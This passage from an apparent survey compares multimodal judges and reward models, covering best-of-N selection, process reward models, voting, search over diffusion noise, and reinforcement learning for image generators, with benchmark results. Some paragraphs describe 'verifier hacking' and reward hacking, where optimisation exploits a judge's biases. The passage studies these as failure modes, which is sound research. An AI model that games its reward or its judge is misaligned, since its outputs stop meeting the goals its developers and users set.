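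Leaving out MSRL's text stage lowered its VL-RewardBench score to 68.8%, while leaving out the final stage lowered it only to 72.6%, so much of a judge's skill carries over from text. The text stage helped less where the image matters most, adding 12.7 points on general questions but only 4.8 on spotting invented details. Voting over 16 judgements raised MSRL's overall score to 77.5%, but its lead over R1-Reward shrinks from 4.5 points to 1.1 when both judges use voting.

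Judges that compare pairs require a lot of computation for best-of-N. A knockout contest among 16 responses takes 15 comparisons, and with 15 votes per comparison the judge has to write 225 analyses. VisualPRM reads each of the 16 responses once and writes no analysis. The accuracy figures for R1-Reward and MSRL don't show how well either judge would work for training a policy, since benchmark accuracy predicted training results poorly in the RewardBench 2 experiments.

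### Small gains over a majority vote

More recent policies have left less room for judges to improve on a vote. In *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (October 2026), Qiao, Zhou and colleagues tested several process models, including their own BayesianPRM, after training all of them on a version of VisualPRM's data.

The researchers separate two causes of error in a step score, the judge's own inaccuracy and a change of policy. Suppose a judge gives a partial solution an 80% chance of success. The strong policy that produced the training labels would finish it correctly 70% of the time, but the weaker policy in use would do so only 40% of the time. The judge's own error is 10 percentage points, and the change of policy adds another 30.

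BayesianPRM has 20 small scoring heads on one shared model. Another network estimates how reliable each head is for each partial solution. The method then shifts weight towards the heads with lower scores by multiplying each head's weight by exp(−score/0.05). If two equally reliable heads give 0.6 and 0.7, the lower one gets 7.4 times as much weight, and the combined score is 0.61 instead of 0.65. This resembles the conservative ensembles that Coste and colleagues tested on text.

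The table shows average accuracy on four benchmarks of visual reasoning, with 16 samples for each method except the first:

| Method | Qwen3-VL-8B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 49.39% | 51.79% |
| Majority vote | 52.19% | 54.32% |
| Standard process model | 52.24% | 54.96% |
| BayesianPRM | 53.05% | 56.50% |

With Qwen3-VL-8B, BayesianPRM scores on average 0.81 points higher than the standard process model, or about eight more correct answers per 1,000 questions. The standard model's scores on individual benchmarks had standard deviations of 0.3 to 1.0 points across three training runs, so this average lead is probably real, but small. The standard model's 0.05-point lead over a majority vote is indistinguishable from zero.

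With this policy, BayesianPRM scored 3.66 points higher than a single answer, but voting without a judge accounted for 2.80 of those points. On MathVision, one of the four benchmarks, voting beat every judge. The judge contributed more with InternVL3-8B, where BayesianPRM scored 2.2 points higher than voting.

BayesianPRM improved the accuracy of the step scores much more than it improved selection. With Qwen3-VL-8B, it cut a standard measure of overestimation by 26%. Lowering all the scores for a question by the same amount makes them more accurate but doesn't change which solution wins. Accurate scores are more useful for deciding how many samples to draw than for choosing among them. If a question's true success rate is 30%, it takes nine samples to have a 95% chance of at least one correct answer. A system relying on a judge's estimate of 60% would draw only four.

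*Nika at ImageCLEF 2026 Task on Multimodal Reasoning* (Baxevanakis and Yang, July 2026) found no benefit from judges. The study used 4,651 exam questions in 11 languages, with the text and any diagrams shown as images. The main policy was Qwen3.5-4B, which has 4 billion parameters.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One answer, up to 1,024 tokens | 69.66% |
| Vote among 8, up to 1,024 tokens | 77.81% |
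| Vote among 8, up to 2,048 tokens | 81.49% |
| Vote among 16, up to 2,048 tokens | 81.64% |
| Vote among 8, with a process model deciding weak votes | 81.40% |
| Vote among 8, with the policy's own critiques deciding weak votes | 81.01% |

Allowing longer responses helped far more than generating more of them. With the shorter length limit, none of the eight responses stated a readable answer on 18.4% of questions, often because they reached the limit first. Replacing Qwen2.5-VL-7B with the smaller but newer Qwen3.5-4B raised accuracy by 11.4 points, more than any search or selection method did.

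The researchers also tried beam search guided by a process model. On the questions in this comparison, beam search scored 80.74% and voting scored 81.13%, but beam search used 8.7 times as much computation. The process model gave almost every step a high score, so it provided little guidance. The policy also reasoned from a written description instead of the image, so it couldn't recover details the description left out.

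The policy's critiques of its own answers were no better at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones. The older model's critiques of its own answers gave correct ones an average score of 0.713 and incorrect ones 0.687. Both policies came from the Qwen family, so other small models might behave differently.

In these experiments, an ordinary process model beat a vote by 2.4 points with InternVL2.5-8B and by 0.6 with InternVL3-8B, and roughly tied it with the Qwen3-VL and Qwen3.5 policies. The benchmarks and judges varied, so the numbers don't form a clean trend. But InternVL2.5 models generated the solutions in VisualPRM's training data, and the judges helped most with policies from the InternVL family. This fits the earlier evidence that a judge works best on responses like those it was trained on.

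### Best-of-N in an image generator

A diffusion model makes an image by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at each step. With the most common samplers, the starting noise determines the image for a given prompt, so choosing among N images means choosing among N starting noises.

Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*, made this search the main way to spend extra computation. The obvious alternative is to remove the noise in more and smaller steps, but that stops helping much after a few dozen steps. The researchers describe three kinds of search:

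- Random search is ordinary best-of-N, applied to randomly drawn starting noises.
- Zero-order search starts from one noise and tries several others close to it. It moves to the one with the best image and repeats.
- Search over paths works on partly denoised images. It adds different fresh noise to each, continues denoising, and keeps the most promising versions.

In the first experiments, an image took 250 runs of the network, so best-of-16 would take 4,000. The model drew objects from the categories of ImageNet, a large photo collection, and the judges were image classifiers that scored how clearly a picture belonged to its category. Random search improved one standard measure of quality, which rewards recognisable images, but the images became much less varied as the search grew. A judge that scores images one at a time cannot reward variety. If it gives its top score to a goldfish seen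 from the side, a large search will return that view every time.

Ma and colleagues call this "verifier hacking", after reward hacking in reinforcement learning. They proposed zero-order search partly to limit it, since each move stays close to the previous noise. They also used several judges together for text prompts and found that no combination of judge and search method was best for every task. *Inference-time Scaling of Diffusion Models through Classical Search* (2025) warns that searched images could serve as adversarial examples against the judge, but suggests using them to train a more robust judge.

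How much a loss of variety matters depends on the use. A designer who asks for twenty different ideas will notice it, but someone who wants one picture of a goldfish may not.

### Judging before the image is finished

A system can save computation by rejecting weak candidates early. *Adaptive Inference-Time Scaling via Early-Step Latent Verification for Image Editing* (2026) describes two earlier methods for models that edit images from instructions. After about 40 of 100 steps, ELECT checks whether the background still matches the original image. ICEdit makes a quick version of each candidate in a few steps, and a vision-language model picks which noise to use for the full run.

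Finishing 16 candidate images at 100 steps each takes 1,600 steps. Checking all 16 at step 40 and finishing only the best takes 700. Early checks are less accurate, though, because an image may still be too noisy to judge well after only a few steps.

Judging can take a large share of the compute. Diffusion models usually work on a compressed version of the image, but a vision-language judge takes the full image as input, so the system must decode each candidate and encode it again for the judge. Bucciarelli, Turri and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Tiny Inference-Time Scaling with Latent Verifiers* by using a judge that takes the generator's hidden states as input, as Li and Zhu's judge does for text. Their generators make an image in a single step, so judging is a relatively large share of the compute.

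The method cut the combined time for generating and judging by 63.3%, so it could consider about 2.7 times as many candidates in the same time. Given equal time, it scored 2.7% higher on GenEval, which tests whether an image contains the requested objects, colours and positions.

### Reinforcement learning for image generators

Developers can use reinforcement learning to train the generator to make better images from ordinary starting noise, instead of searching for better noise.

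GRPO can't train a standard diffusion model directly because it needs the probability of each choice the policy makes, and the usual sampler makes no random choices after the starting noise. Flow-GRPO, published in May 2025, solves this for flow-matching models, which are closely related to diffusion models. It adds fresh noise at every step in a way that preserves the overall distribution of images. Each step then has a known probability, as a token in a text response does, so GRPO can compare groups of images as it compares groups of responses.

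Flow-GRPO raised the GenEval accuracy of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from 63% to 95%, and its accuracy at rendering requested text from 59% to 92%. The rewards came from automatic checks for objects and text, so the results resemble training on verifiable rewards more than training on human preferences. The tests used the same kinds of checks as the training. Removing the KL penalty lowered image quality in these two tasks, and with a learned preference reward it made the images for a prompt nearly alike.

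Two projects from September 2025 each used the same judge for selection and training. RewardDance, from ByteDance, compares an image with a reference image and uses the probability of the word "yes" as the score. Its developers built judges with up to 26 billion parameters and found that the larger ones kept reward variance high during reinforcement learning, which they interpret as resistance to reward hacking. But a judge with high reward variance can still be inaccurate, as Razin and colleagues found with text.

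EditScore judges edited images and comes in sizes from 7 to 72 billion parameters. It can average several judgements of the same edit. Its developers used it to choose among edits and to train OmniGen2, an open image generator. They report that EditScore provided a useful training signal, while even the largest open vision-language models did not.

Using the same judge for training and selection carries the same risk as with text. Suppose a judge gives slightly higher scores to images with vivid colours. Best-of-16 returns the most vivid of 16 ordinary images, which may look fine. Training can push every image towards colours that the original generator never used, and selection with the same judge then returns the most oversaturated one. People can spot this failure at a glance, but they have to check the source to find an unsupported claim in a summary.

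### How researchers test multimodal judges

*Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) contains 5,211 pairs of responses to prompts with images. The pairs cover general questions, preferences, knowledge, reasoning, safety and short visual questions. For the knowledge and mathematics questions, both responses in a pair came from the same model, so that a judge couldn't rely on differences in style. Experts, who were paid $250 an hour, then checked the reasoning and rejected 40% of the remaining pairs in these categories because the response with the correct answer had reached it through flawed reasoning. Labels based only on final answers can therefore be unreliable for visual questions.

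Guessing would score 50% on this benchmark, and the best models at the time, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 72%. By March 2026, Wang, Huo and colleagues had reported 91.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. They averaged over categories instead of over all pairs, which raises GPT-4o's score from 70.8% to 74.9%, so the two results aren't exactly comparable. That increase is too small to explain most of the improvement.

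The successor, *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat et al., 2025), is harder and also covers models that make images. It has 1,000 pairs for each of four tasks: generating images, editing them, writing responses that mix text and images, and reasoning with images. Experts labelled the pairs, and the team kept only those on which the experts strongly agreed.

| Judge | Accuracy |
|---|---|
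| People | over 90% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75–80% |
| GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66–75% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, the best open model | 64% |
| GPT-4o | 59% |

These scores date from December 2025, so newer models may do better. GPT-4o's result matters for older work because many teams used that model to label preference data or grade results. Accuracy also varied by type of prompt. The supplement to *Multimodal RewardBench 2* reports that judges scored only 47% to 66% on image prompts from WISE, a benchmark that requires world knowledge, and 54% to 83% on edits involving text.

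For video, *Omni-Reward* cites VideoGen-RewardBench, which tests judgements of visual quality, motion and how well the video matches the prompt. A judge that scores frames one at a time could miss a fault in the motion even if it judged every frame correctly.

Hu and colleagues found that accuracy on their benchmark correlated strongly with success in best-of-N selection. This makes the benchmark useful for ruling out weak judges, but Li and colleagues' results with VL-RewardBench suggest it may not be enough to choose between two similar ones.
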